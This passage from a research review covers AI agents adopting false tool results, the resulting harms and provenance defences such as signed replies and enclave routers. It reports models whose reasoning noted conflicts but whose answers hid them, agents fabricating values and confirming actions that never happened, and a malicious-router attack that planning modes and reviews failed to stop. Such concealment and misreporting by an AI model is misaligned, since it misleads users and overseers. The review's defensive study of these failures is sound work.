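Models that adopted web search results were often acting reasonably by the formula above. They knew only about half the answers, so they should usually accept the results of a search engine that is right more often than that. The override rates in arithmetic are harder to justify. Four GPT models solved 85% to 94% of the problems alone, but they still adopted the false result 49% to 60% of the time on problems they could solve.

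Even so, an agent that accepts code's output over its own answer does not prove its judgement is bad. If it assumes that code almost never miscalculates, it will accept the output, and in ordinary use it will usually be right to do so.

No model resisted false results from all three tools. Muse Glimmer adopted 4.9% of the false code results but 67.7% of the false search results. The researchers also gave 90 of the search questions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These models adopted the false answer in 49% to 59% of cases, with override rates of 33% to 40%. Each model answered each question only once per condition, so the individual rates are uncertain. The 95% interval for Sonnet 5's override rate is 14% to 55%.

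The highest rates came from a test in which a sub-agent read a long document and reported on it. Seven models then answered a multiple-choice question about the document, and they adopted the report's false claim in 94.7% of cases. The override rate was 91.9%, but some of the correct answers that the report overrode were probably lucky guesses. Without a report, the models got only 40.3% of these questions right, and guessing among four options would give 25%.

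### Which errors agents reject

Agents do pay attention to the content of a result. In web search, they adopted plausible wrong answers 68.0% of the time, but invented names and absurd numbers only 36.9% of the time. They adopted answers borrowed from an unrelated question, such as "11" for the German chancellor, 12.6% of the time.

The code results suggest that agents reject false results more often when they can check them easily. When the false number kept the correct sign, agents adopted it 56.3% of the time, compared with 14.7% when the sign was reversed. A model can often tell what sign a result should have without doing the full calculation. Among errors that kept the sign, agents adopted 20.5% in addition and 64.4% in multiplication, which is harder to do mentally.

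Agents also trusted search more when their knowledge was likely to be outdated. The adoption rate rose from 59.7% for facts that never change to 76.6% for facts that change quickly. But the override rate stayed between 53% and 57% for all kinds of facts, so knowing a permanent fact gave little extra protection. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II, a monkey, after reading false search results.

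A tool's report can even override what a model sees. In *ToolGate*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that answers questions about images. When a text message confirmed that a tool had detected an object in the image, the model gave a 99% probability that the object was visible. When the message falsely reported that the tool had found no such object, the probability fell to 14%.

The tools' own mistakes did less damage. In 309 calls, the tool was wrong and the agent had been about to give the correct answer. The agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them (13.9%). This is a rough estimate, because another model judged whether the tools were right, and two rounds of its judgements differed on 35% of the cases.

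### Doubts that don't reach the user

The strongest evidence that agents accept results despite their own doubts is their behavior before they answer. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, nearly every model ran code more often when the output was false than when it was correct, apparently because something about the false output prompted another attempt.

Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers had the full text of this reasoning for two versions of Qwen, a family of open-weight models, and looked at runs in which the model adopted a false code result. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% of these runs for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, and contained the correct value in 73% and 64%, respectively. Yet none of the smaller model's 355 final answers included a warning to the user, and 12 of the larger model's 173 did.

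In web search, the reasoning mentioned a conflict in 50% and 59% of the runs that ended with the false answer. Only one of those 1,401 final answers included a warning to the user.

A "conflict" here can also be a remark about rounding or formatting, so the first pair of figures overstates how often the models doubted the value itself, and the figures for the correct value are more informative. The researchers could read only summaries of the GPT models' reasoning, which mentioned conflicts in 4% to 15% of cases. It is unclear whether these models had fewer doubts or the summaries left them out.

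Across all 14 models, 4.2% of the final answers that repeated false search or code results included a warning to the user. Most of these warnings came from Muse Glimmer, and the rate without it was 1.5%.

Agents may accept a result even after another program has flagged it as suspect. Dip and colleagues had a separate model use the results of a consistency check to judge the counts from their faulty catalogue. When this judge flagged a count, the agent still reported it in 77.4% of runs, compared with 64.4% when the harness attached a warning to the count instead.

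The agents noticed the warnings. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 in fault-free runs to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. But the task asked for a number, and the agents had no better one to offer. Dip and colleagues conclude that agents give a number by default, and found far fewer wrong answers when the prompt also allowed agents to say the count could not be determined.

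### The same number from a user

Agents can be more likely to accept a false number when it appears as a tool result. Yang and colleagues gave six models the same false code results in three ways. The models adopted 40.2% of them when they were presented as tool results, 3.8% when they appeared under a heading for background material, and 1.8% when the user stated them.

So the models could usually reject these numbers. They may have accepted them from the tool because the prompt in that version told the agent to use the code executor and so left the calculation to the tool. A model that reads a number in the user's message still has to solve the problem itself.

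However, models do not always adopt tool results more often than other text. For web search, the adoption rate was 75.4% for tool results, 77.4% for text from the user and 82.7% for background material. A model can redo arithmetic but often cannot redo a search from memory.

### Does reasoning help?

The studies disagree about whether models that reason before answering are better at spotting false results. Kraishan compared three reasoning models with models from the same families that answer directly. The reasoning models treated faults as a problem 9.3 percentage points less often on average. The gap was 16.6 points for Qwen, 6.2 for Claude and 4.0 for DeepSeek. The reasoning models were more likely to change their next step after a fault, but they recovered about as often as the direct-answering models.

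Yang and colleagues found the opposite with two sizes of Qwen. The reasoning versions adopted fewer plausible errors from all three tools. Adoption was 18 to 19 points lower in web search and 13 to 19 points lower in code.

When Kaynar and colleagues had their four models act directly, without reasoning, the share of runs that ended in a fabricated answer rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. With partial results, it rose from 38% to 52%. The share of correct answers barely changed, so reasoning helped mainly by making agents more likely to report that they had no answer.

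Sun and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they asked GPT-3.5 to explain its steps, its accuracy with the broken calculator rose from 23% to 46%.

The choice of model family can't explain the conflict, since Qwen appears on both sides. The studies measured different things:

- Kraishan counted only the problems that agents mentioned in writing, whereas Yang and colleagues looked at whether the false value was in the final answer.
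- Most of the faults in Kraishan's comparison came with an error message, so the result says little about silent failures in particular.
- Yang and colleagues' tasks gave reasoning models a chance to work out the answer again. The smaller Qwen model solved 66% of the arithmetic problems without a tool when it answered directly and 88% when it reasoned first. In Kraishan's simulated environments, no amount of calculation would reveal a car's true fuel level.

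Reasoning therefore probably helps most when the model can reach the answer another way or detect that something is missing. It does not ensure that the model will tell the user about the problem, since the Qwen models had doubts that they did not report.

### Do instructions to check results help?

Developers can also tell an agent to be careful. Researchers have tried several such instructions, with very different results.

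| Study | Instruction | Could the model find the right value itself? | What the study measured | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | The tool can be wrong, so verify its output | Usually | Correct answers, GPT-3.5 | 46% | 81% |
| Sun and colleagues | The same | Usually | Correct answers, GPT-4 | 86% | 89% |
| Yang and colleagues, code | Verify a conflicting result with another tool call | Usually | Adoption rate | 40.2% | 30.4% |
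| Yang and colleagues, search | The same | About half the time | Adoption rate | 75.4% | 70.0% |
| Liu, Song and colleagues | Distrust tools that contradict the image | Usually | Probability given to a visible object | 14% | 46% |
| Kraishan | Briefly check whether each result is what you expected | Sometimes | Silent faults noticed | 60.6% | 59.6% |
| Dip and colleagues | General caution | No | Wrong answers | 74.0% | 73.3% |
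| Dip and colleagues | A checklist for each result | No | Wrong answers | 74.0% | 72.3% |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Never make up a value that no tool returned | Not from the partial data | Fabricated answers, partial results | 38% | 40% |

The instructions helped mainly when the model could reach the answer on its own. GPT-3.5 can work through a short equation when given a reason to. But when an agent reads 150 from the tissue catalogue, nothing about the number shows that the server ignored a filter, however cautious the agent is.

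Kaynar and colleagues' instruction reduced fabricated answers when the tool reported an error, for example from 15% to 6% when the tool denied access. It did not help with partial results, because an agent that adds up half the rows does not detect that its total is made up.

Kraishan suggests that the results also differ from Sun and colleagues' because their models had to assess a single output, whereas Kraishan's agents had to notice a fault in the middle of a longer task. The wording of the instructions also differed, since Sun and colleagues told the models outright that the tool could be wrong. Kraishan tried only one instruction, on two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, so other wording might work better.

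Yang and colleagues' experiment may understate the value of a second search, because their agents got the same false answer however they searched. A real second source might contradict the first. The models also differed widely, which the averages don't show. The instruction to verify cut GPT-5.4-nano's adoption of false code results from 60.4% to 31.3% but made no difference to Gemma 4 31B.

Caution can also make agents less accurate when the tools work. Yang and colleagues also instructed agents to compare each result with what they already knew. This lowered adoption in web search from 75.4% to 67.6%, but accuracy when the results were correct fell from 94.2% to 90.9%. Most of this loss came from one Qwen model, whose accuracy fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. That model also saw the false answer on only about half of the questions, down from 90%, probably because it had stopped searching and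 started answering from memory.

A warning about a specific result gives the agent more information than general advice does, but its effect also depends on the model. In Dip and colleagues' tests, warnings from the harness cut GPT-5.6 Sol's wrong answers from 89.4% to 11.3%. For GPT-5.6 Terra, they fell only from 62.3% to 53.9%, and for GPT-5.6 Luna they rose from 59.0% to 63.2%. Seven open-weight models averaged 70.1% wrong answers with the warnings and 74.0% without.

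### Reliability labels

If agents accept false results because they don't know how reliable a tool is, one remedy is to tell them. Yang and colleagues labeled each false search result and asked six models to take the label into account. Some labels named a source, such as Reuters or Reddit, and others rated the result's reliability.

| Label on the false result | Adoption rate |
|---|---|
| None | 75.4% |
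| Reliability: high | 74.9% |
| Reliability: 0.95 | 73.7% |
| Reliability: 0.10 | 71.5% |
| Reliability: low | 70.3% |

The labels moved adoption in the right direction, but only slightly. An agent that treated 0.10 as the probability that a result was correct should prefer its own answer whenever its confidence in that answer exceeded 10%. The models could answer about half the questions on their own, but still adopted 71.5% of the false answers. This may be partly because every result in a search had the same label, so the agent had no higher-rated result to choose. When the prompt didn't mention the labels, they had no clear effect.

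Reliability labels can also be wrong. A search provider can't mark a result as unreliable unless it knows about the problem, and a malicious router could change the label from "low" to "high" when it changes the answer.

### Training and steering

Yang and colleagues also tried to train three open-weight models to resist false search results. The most consistent method used pairs of responses to the same false result to teach the model to prefer the one that resisted. Adoption of false results fell by 4.8 points for Qwen and by 1.1 and 1.4 points for the other two models, but the two smaller changes could be due to chance.

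Training on examples of successful runs sometimes made models worse. After this training, GPT-OSS-20B's rate of adopting false answers rose by 12.1 points, and its accuracy when given correct results fell by 11.0 points. Adding examples in which a model resisted a false result did not solve the problem. Rewarding correct answers had little effect.

These were small experiments. The preference method used 327 pairs, and only 64 of the examples of successful runs showed a model resisting a false result. Qwen had also generated the examples for all three models. The results show that a small amount of standard training is not enough to fix the problem, but they don't rule out better results with more data.

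The researchers also trained a simple classifier on each model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Using only runs in which the model had accepted the result, the classifier could distinguish correct code results from false ones almost perfectly. This doesn't prove that the models' activations represented whether a result was false, because the classifier may have detected side effects of the corruption, such as an impossible sign.

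The researchers then changed each model's activations during a run to push it towards the state associated with false results. A gentle push lowered Qwen's adoption rate from 58% to 45% and raised its accuracy when given false results from 23% to 29%. A strong push lowered adoption to 3%, but accuracy when given correct results fell from 100% to 10%. For Gemma, a gentle push lowered adoption only from 28% to 25%, and accuracy when given false results fell from 17% to 7%. Gemma accepted slightly fewer false numbers but more often gave other wrong numbers instead.

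## What harm follows?

The harm from a misdirected result depends on what the agent does with it. An agent that reads a count of 20 human liver samples instead of 60 may report the wrong number, order 40 samples the institute doesn't need, or save the wrong count in its notes for next month. If its request reached the wrong party, that party has also learned what the agent asked.

### Wrong answers

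A wrong answer is hard to recover from because the user has no reason to look elsewhere. Kaynar and colleagues point out that users can still deal with unavailable data if they are told about it, but not with a fabrication they don't know about. Yang and colleagues found that the agent seldom warns users.

Google's advice to put glue in pizza sauce was a public example and easy to spot, but scientific results are harder to judge by eye. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited 15 scientific tools that agents can call through the ToolUniverse environment. They found calls that appeared to succeed although some information or functionality was missing, and these gaps carried through into scientific outputs that looked valid. Missing information is a broader category than misdirection, but the researchers found these faults in real tools and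 had not planted them.

### When a misleading tool is worse than none

A false result could cancel the benefit of having a tool, or it could leave the agent worse off than if it had no tool at all. Zhang and colleagues, who gave agents paragraphs they had not asked for, designed their experiment to distinguish the two. Their agents had eight steps in which to search a collection of Wikipedia-like pages, look up text on a page and give an answer. The prompt, available actions and model settings stayed the same, and only the content of the replies changed, giving the agent the right evidence, misleading evidence or no evidence. With no evidence, the agent still worked through the same loop but had to answer from memory.

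| Task | Model | Right evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER | Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| FEVER | Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 |
| GSM8K with a calculator | Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

HotpotQA questions require facts from several pages, and their answers are scored by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer. The other rows give the percentage of correct answers. FEVER tasks require judging whether evidence supports a claim. GSM8K consists of math word problems, for which the false calculator shifted whole numbers by about 10%.

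In every row, the misleading tool was worse than none. A better search engine didn't change this. When the researchers made the genuine search return the pages known to contain the answer, Qwen's score with the right evidence rose to 54.9, but its score with misleading evidence stayed at 4.8. Misleading paragraphs closer to the question's topic raised the score with misleading evidence only to 9.5.

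This doesn't mean that an agent should give up a tool that sometimes misleads it. Suppose that a tool misleads the agent throughout a share *x* of questions and works properly on the rest. The agent does better without the tool only if *x* is greater than:

(right evidence − no evidence) / (right evidence − misleading evidence)

For Qwen on HotpotQA, the break-even point is 22.5 / 40.1, or about 56%. For GPT-4o, it is 13.1 / 63.0, or about 21%. GPT-4o, the stronger model, breaks even sooner because it can answer more questions without a tool, so a good tool improves its results less and a bad one harms them more.

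The low scores don't distinguish false answers from missing ones. An agent that admitted it had found nothing useful would also score close to zero. GPT-4o used 7.81 of its eight steps on average when the evidence was misleading, so it may often have run out of steps before it reached an answer. Getting no answer is less dangerous for a user than getting a confident wrong one.

The exception to this pattern came when only the first search was misleading and later ones worked normally. Qwen then scored 39.1, well above its 22.3 without evidence and not far below its 44.8 with the right evidence. The later searches gave it a chance to recover. But in a separate test, Zhang and colleagues found that corrupting only Qwen's first search result caused a large share of the total damage. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless the kind of misleading text made the difference. GPT-4o was much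 less affected by a single bad result and failed mainly when the bad results continued.

Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and the version of GPT-4o in the study all date from 2024, so the exact scores are weak evidence of how current agents perform. The ordering seems to hold in newer models, at least for arithmetic. Yang and colleagues' 14 models solved 85.3% of their arithmetic problems without a tool. When the code executor returned plausible but false numbers, the models adopted them in 35.5% of runs, so they were right in at most 64.5%. This comparison is less strict than the one by Zhang and colleagues, because the prompts differed as well as the results.

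### Two wrong results in one task

Many tasks need more than one tool, and a wrong result from any of them can spoil the answer. Yang and colleagues wrote 54 problems in which an agent had to find a literary fact, match it to a number in a table and then calculate with that number. The agent found the fact through either web search or a sub-agent that summarised the text, and ran code for the calculation. The researchers made both results wrong but plausible. The false calculation result always had the right sign, which removed the easiest clue to the error.

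| Tools | Accuracy, both results correct | Accuracy, both results false | False fact adopted | False calculation adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent and code | 98.8% | 26.2% | 49.1% | 55.0% |
| Search and code | 98.4% | 19.8% | 62.6% | 52.7% |

The fall in accuracy is about what one would expect from the separate adoption rates. If adopting one error were independent of adopting the other, an agent would avoid both in (1 − 0.491) × (1 − 0.550) ≈ 23% of the sub-agent runs and (1 − 0.626) × (1 − 0.527) ≈ 18% of the search runs. The match is only rough, because some runs never received both false results, but there is no sign that contradictions between the two helped the agents catch either one. These problems left little room for contradiction, since a false fact led to a different number in the table and the calculation with that number still made sense.

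All six models were smaller or open-weight, and each attempted each problem once per condition. The researchers did not corrupt one tool at a time, so the experiment can't show which of the two errors did more damage.

### Wrong actions

A wrong result leads to a wrong action when the agent uses it to decide what to do next. The airline agents that He and colleagues tested often confirmed flight changes that had not happened, and a real customer who relied on such a confirmation could miss a flight. The credential mix-up in Terraform's MCP server could have led an agent to change another company's infrastructure while reporting that it had changed its own company's.

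An attacker who controls a router can change an agent's tool call directly, without influencing the agent's decision. Liu and colleagues had found routers that do this, but had not traced the effects through a whole programming task. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, published in July 2026, traced them using the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode.

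The researchers wrote 400 malicious tool calls by hand, 100 in each of four groups: running harmful code, adding bugs to the software, sending out private data, and installing compromised components. They chose three tasks at random from SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real problems reported on GitHub. They recorded a normal run of each task, then replayed it through their own router, which inserted one malicious call at a random point. In the crudest version, the call replaced the model's response. In subtler versions, the router kept the genuine calls or rewrote the explanation so that the malicious call seemed to belong. Each combination of agent and version took 1,200 runs, one for every pairing of a malicious call with a task.

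None of the agents blocked the malicious calls on any of the three tasks. In these runs, the agents could act without asking the user, but the more restrictive settings the researchers tried, such as planning modes and automatic reviews, did not block any calls either. Claude Code's planning mode is not supposed to change files, but it enforces this through instructions to the model, which cannot stop an inserted call that the model didn't make. The automatic reviews failed because the requests for review went through the same router.

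One task was to fix a false alarm in SQLFluff, a program that checks database code. The agent made a plan and read the relevant rule and its tests. On the fourth turn, the router inserted a command that downloaded a script from the internet and ran it, and no review interrupted the run.

A developer might not notice anything wrong with the finished work. With Claude Code and the crudest version of the attack, the share of tasks solved fell by 0.9 percentage points with two DeepSeek models and by 7.3 with Kimi-2.7 Code and Qwen3.6-Plus. But the experiment's design may understate the disruption. According to the paper, the router kept replaying the model's recorded responses after the malicious call. A live model would have received the output of a command it had not written, and might have stopped or alerted the developer.

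Outside checks stopped some of the attacks. A list of approved web addresses and software packages blocked 31% to 44% of the malicious calls. Separate models that reviewed each call over a direct connection blocked 39% to 64%, but 9% to 53% of the calls they blocked were harmless.

These rates measure only whether a call was stopped before it ran, not whether it achieved its purpose. They come from three tasks, so we can infer little from them about how well the attack would work in other kinds of programming. The router changed the model's calls rather than the tools' results, so the study can't show how often a false result would lead a coding agent to take a harmful step on its own.

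### Disclosure to another party

Data can leak even if the agent doesn't trust the reply, because the agent has already sent the data in its request. One event can also cause both a leak and a wrong answer, as in the message collision in the MCP software kit.

Disclosure is the harm with the most evidence from outside the laboratory. Asana's bug may have exposed some customers' data to others, and some router operators used login keys or took funds that researchers had planted. According to the router study, the malicious versions of LiteLLM released in March 2026 also collected users' credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. But the evidence that agents give private data to a substituted tool comes from tests, such as the one with replaced WebMCP tools.

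The amount at risk grows during a task, because a router that turns malicious at the fiftieth call can also read the results of the first 49. A leak is also harder to undo than a wrong answer. An institute can correct a false count by querying the catalogue again over a different route, but it can't take back a list of samples that someone else has copied.

### False records that later runs reuse

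Many agents keep a memory, a store of notes outside the model that the harness can search in later sessions. Suppose the agent saves the note "60 samples needed, 20 in stock" after a router has changed the count. A month later, the institute may have stopped using that router, but the note is still there. The agent gets the false number from its own records, so it may not call the catalogue at all. Unless the note includes its source, nobody can tell whether the number came through the router.

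In *MemDoctor*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied how incorrect records mislead an assistant that remembers conversations and images. In their example, the assistant stores a picture of a wallflower under the name frangipani. When the user later asks for photos of frangipani, the assistant finds the record, cites it as evidence and returns the wrong picture. The answer looks well supported because the record is labelled frangipani.

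On one set of test conversations, a small model gave 467 wrong answers. The researchers traced 394 of these failures to their origin by replacing the output of each stage with a correct version and checking when the answer became correct. In 62% of the traced failures, the problem began before the model started to answer: 34% when it retrieved records, 18% when it first wrote them and 10% when it updated them.

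The researchers also planted errors in the memory, including false and missing facts. Replaying a conversation can change a model's answers even if every fact stays the same, so they compared each run with one in which they only reordered the sentences. Of 267 answers that became wrong, 209 became right again when the researchers undid the one planted error. Another 55 were due to chance or also occurred in the comparison runs. The errors did the most harm when no other record contained the same fact.

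Correcting the conversation is not enough if the false record stays in memory. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a false statement in a model's reply and controlled whether it entered the memory, shaped the user's next question, did both or did neither. Across 144 conversations with two 7-billion-parameter models, the error's influence generally faded over time, but it lasted longer when the error had entered the memory. Sometimes the error disappeared from the model's ordinary replies but came back when the researchers asked about it directly.

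| What the researchers corrected | Reduction in the remaining error |
|---|---|
| The line of questions | 27.5% |
| The memory | 70.2% |
| Both | 98.3% |

An agent can also create a new false record from an old one. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes between an error that affects later behaviour and one that the agent writes into a new rule. For example, an agent that repeatedly reads that the institute has 150 human liver samples might conclude that it never needs to order more. Deleting the record of 150 samples would leave that rule in place.

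In the studies by Jiang and colleagues and by Xiao and colleagues, none of the errors came from tools. Some were the assistant's own mistakes, and the researchers planted the others. The studies therefore show the effects of a false record once an agent has stored it, but not how often agents store a misdirected result.

### How the risk adds up over a long task

Even if misdirection is rare, an agent that makes many calls has many chances to encounter it. Suppose that someone or something substitutes 1% of all tool results. This figure is an assumption for the sake of the calculation, not a measurement. Suppose also that the agent adopts 68% of the substituted results, the average rate for plausible errors in web search, and that each call is independent of the others. The chance that a single call leads the agent to adopt a false result is 0.01 × 0.68 = 0.0068. For a task with 50 calls,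 the chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.0068)⁵⁰ ≈ 29%

With the 35.5% adoption rate for code, the figure would be about 16%. Neither figure is the chance of a wrong final answer, because some of the 50 results may not affect that answer.

Real faults are often correlated. A server that ignores a filter will probably do so each time the agent uses that filter, and a malicious router may handle every call in a task. In the table, the overall share of substituted results is fixed and only their grouping varies.

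| Share of results substituted (assumed) | Each call independent | In runs of ten calls | All 50 calls in a task or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 29% | 5% | 1% |
| 10% | 97% | 41% | 10% |

If the substitutions come in groups, they affect fewer tasks, but each affected task receives more false results. In the 1% row, tasks average 0.34 adopted errors in all three cases. When the calls are independent, an affected task usually contains just one adopted error. When a fault covers the whole task, 99 tasks in 100 contain none and the other contains about 34.

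If no task received more than one substitution, slightly more tasks would be affected than if the substitutions were independent. But the chance that a task is affected can't exceed 50 × 0.0068 = 34%, however the errors are arranged.

Each error can also do more damage when errors are grouped, because an agent whose results are all false has nothing to compare them with. When errors are scattered, the agent still gets good results that may expose the bad ones, as in the test where Qwen recovered from a misleading first search.

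## Can an agent prove where a result came from?

Even when an agent has no good result to compare a bad one with, the harness can check where each result came from. It can establish which machine it reached, which version of a tool it called, and which source produced an answer, though none of this shows that the answer is true.

### Certificates

A TLS certificate links a public key to an internet address, and an organisation called a certificate authority vouches for the link. When the harness connects to the tissue catalogue's MCP server, it uses the certificate to confirm that it has reached the right machine, but only for that connection. The certificate doesn't identify the database behind the server or any router that handles the result later.

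Some clients accept only a specific certificate (certificate pinning) or require both sides to present a certificate. According to Crosley, Liu and colleagues point out in their router study that neither measure shows whether a router passed on the model's reply unchanged.

Since July 2026, MCP servers should give their name in the metadata of every result, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). The name helps with record-keeping but doesn't prove where the result came from, because anyone who can change the result can also change the name.

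### Pinned versions and signed descriptions

A client can also check that a tool is still the one its user approved. It computes a hash of the tool's code or description, a short fingerprint that changes if any character changes, and rejects later versions with a different hash. A digital signature also identifies the publisher. The publisher creates it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it.

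An approved version of a tool can still be unsafe. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) explains that the signature on an MCP release covers the code and all its dependencies, including any hidden routine or compromised component. If the tool runs on someone else's server, the client receives only the description, so it can't hash the code.

In *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2025) tested signed tool descriptions as one of three defences against malicious descriptions. The client accepted a description only if its signature was valid, a second language model judged whether the chosen tool was safe to use, and rules checked calls while the agent worked. The agents ran on GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.5, with six tools from a mock company system. They made unsafe tool calls in up to 36% of trials without the full set of defences and in 15% with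 it.

Those figures don't isolate the effect of the signatures. When a description changed after approval, the agents blocked 59% to 73% of the calls, depending on the model, but the researchers had relaxed validation for this test. A strictly enforced signature check would reject every changed description unless the attacker had the publisher's key. When the description was malicious from the start, the agents blocked only 42% to 60% of the calls. A signature check wouldn't help in that case, because the publisher would have signed the malicious text.

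The attackers in this experiment could change only descriptions. Replacing the code behind a tool would leave its signed description valid.

### A signature on each answer

An agent can prove that an answer came from the catalogue only if the catalogue signs the answer itself. The signature also has to cover the request, or someone could attach a genuine answer to the wrong question. It should also cover a nonce, a random number that the harness creates for one call only, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.

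Guan (2026), in *AEX*, designed a signature of this kind for replies from language models. Applied to the tissue catalogue, a signed reply could look like this:

| Field | Value | What it ties the answer to |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The name of the catalogue's key | The catalogue |
| Request | Hash of "count samples, species human, tissue liver" | The question |
| Nonce | 8f2c…41 | This particular call |
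| Time | 7 October 2026, 10:15 UTC | The moment of the answer |
| Result | 60 | The content |

The catalogue joins the fields together (written ‖) and signs them with its secret key:

signature = Sign(secret key, source ‖ H(request) ‖ nonce ‖ time ‖ result)

The harness checks the signature with the catalogue's public key and compares the request hash and nonce with its own records. Each substitution then fails at a different point, or doesn't fail at all:

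| What happened | What the harness receives | Which check fails |
|---|---|---|
| An intermediary changed the count | 20, with a signature made for 60 | The signature doesn't fit the result |
| Another client's answer arrived | 90, correctly signed for a count of mouse samples | Request and nonce |
| Someone resent last year's answer to the same question | 52, correctly signed last year | Nonce |
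| A different server answered | 20, signed with a different key | Source |
| An intermediary changed the count and removed the signature | 20, unsigned | None, unless the harness rejects unsigned replies |
| A helper tool replaced "human" with "mouse" before the agent wrote its request | 90, correctly signed for mouse samples | None, because the agent did ask for mouse samples |

The harness must obtain the catalogue's public key by a route the attacker doesn't control. Otherwise, a malicious intermediary can supply its own key and use it to sign false answers. *AEX* has the same limit. If a client trusts the wrong signer, a valid signature proves only that this signer made it.

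Where the result is signed also matters. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) describes signed receipts that contain the tool's name, the arguments, a hash of the output and the time. A proxy between the agent and its tools produces the receipts, so if someone changed the output before it reached the proxy, the receipt would still be valid. In *Agentic AI Defense* (2026), the server adds a signed field to each tool result, using a secret key that never leaves the server. Checking the field requires the same key, so an outside agent couldn't verify it by itself.

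A nonce makes shared caches useless, because an answer from a cache fails the check just as one that an attacker resends does. A harness that tolerates slightly old data could accept a signature without a matching nonce if the signed time is recent enough, but an attacker could then resend answers within that period.

Honest intermediaries also change messages, for example by reordering fields or adding a tracking number. *AEX* therefore converts each message to a standard form before hashing it, and lets the client choose which top-level fields of the request to include. If the client lists the fields, the hash also records which of them were absent, so an intermediary can't add one without being detected.

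Language models often send replies in pieces, and a signature on each piece alone wouldn't reveal that one was missing. Guan links the pieces in a chain:

chainᵢ = H(chainᵢ₋₁ ‖ H(*i*, pieceᵢ))

The chain starts from a hash of the request, and each value depends on everything before it. Removing, adding or reordering a piece therefore changes the final value, which the service signs. Signed checkpoints along the way can let the agent verify what it has received so far. Without them, the agent could act on an early piece before learning that the final signature was wrong.

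### Signatures on both sides of a router

A signed answer from the catalogue doesn't protect the agent from a malicious router, which can still change the 60 to a 20 after the harness has checked the signature. If the router changes "human" to "mouse" in the model's request, the catalogue will sign a correct answer to the altered request.

*Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme called sign-c that covers both requests and replies. The company that runs the model signs the parts of each reply that the agent will act on, such as a tool's name and arguments. A small program on the user's computer checks the signature before the harness runs the tool call. The same program signs each outgoing request so the company can detect changes made in transit.

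The researchers installed sign-c on new-api, a widely used open-source router. It rejected every altered reply and no genuine ones, and added 0.0167% to response time, or about 1.7 milliseconds for a ten-second reply. Signing the whole message would have caused false alarms, because honest routers reformat it. The program also remembers which routes use signatures, so a router can't avoid the check by deleting the signatures.

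Protecting the whole path of a catalogue query would take three signatures. The model company would sign the tool call, the catalogue would sign the answer, and the user would sign the conversation that goes back to the model. Signatures don't stop a router from reading and copying what it forwards. To prevent that, Sign-c has an optional encryption layer that hides everything except the information needed for forwarding.

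### Routers in sealed hardware

A router can prove what code it runs even if the model company offers no signatures. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, an isolated area of memory that the owner of the machine can't read or change. The platform computes a measurement, which is a hash of the exact program loaded into the enclave, and signs an attestation, a statement that contains the measurement.

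*The Proxy Knows Too Much* presents AEGIS, a router that uses an enclave to forward messages. Logins, billing and the choice of account stay outside the enclave, where the operator can manage them without seeing the messages. The procedure is:

1. The operator publishes the enclave's source code and records the release in a public log that nobody can edit afterwards.
2. The client reviews the code, builds the program from it and checks that the measurement matches the published one.
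3. At the start of each session, the client sends a nonce. The enclave returns an attestation with its measurement, the nonce and a hash of its TLS certificate.
4. The client checks the platform's signature, confirms that debugging is off and compares all three values.
5. Only if everything matches does the client send the conversation, over the connection that belongs to that certificate.

The nonce shows that the attestation is new, and the certificate hash shows that it belongs to the current connection. *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents* (2026) similarly points out that when a system combines an attestation with a separate proof, an attacker could pair a new attestation with an old proof that is still valid if the two don't contain the same nonce.

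A signature on a reply lets the client detect a change, but only after the router has read the request. With AEGIS, the client sends nothing until it knows which code will receive the message. The operator also can't redirect messages to another address, because the list of permitted destinations is part of the measured program.

The researchers tried four attacks: rewriting commands, swapping software packages, tampering only under certain conditions, and copying secrets. All four worked on an ordinary router and failed on AEGIS. Tool results should also be protected on their way to the model, because the enclave also forwards requests unchanged.

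AEGIS added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request. The same forwarding program without an enclave added 3.7 milliseconds, so the enclave accounts for about 2 milliseconds. A model call takes around a second, so users wouldn't notice this delay. It grows with message size, to 52 milliseconds for 1 megabyte and 183 for 4, which could matter for agents that resend a long conversation with images on every round.

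The client still has to trust several things:

- **The code review.** The core of the program is only 851 lines long, but an attestation proves which code is running, not that the code is harmless. The researchers planted ten faults to see whether coding agents could do the review. Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight.
- **The hardware.** Siddique (2026), in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, notes that an attack called TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from fully patched AMD and Intel systems with equipment costing under $1,000. It required physical access to the machine. The AEGIS prototype runs on a different platform, Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, but the attack shows that such hardware isn't infallible.
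- **The next connection.** The enclave checks the model company's certificate in the usual way, so a certificate authority that issued a false one could defeat it. The design also assumes that the company and its model are honest.

The operator can still observe the size and timing of encrypted messages. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* acknowledges that this information can be enough to reconstruct some of a streamed reply. AEGIS doesn't pad messages to hide their length.

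### Defences that need no cooperation

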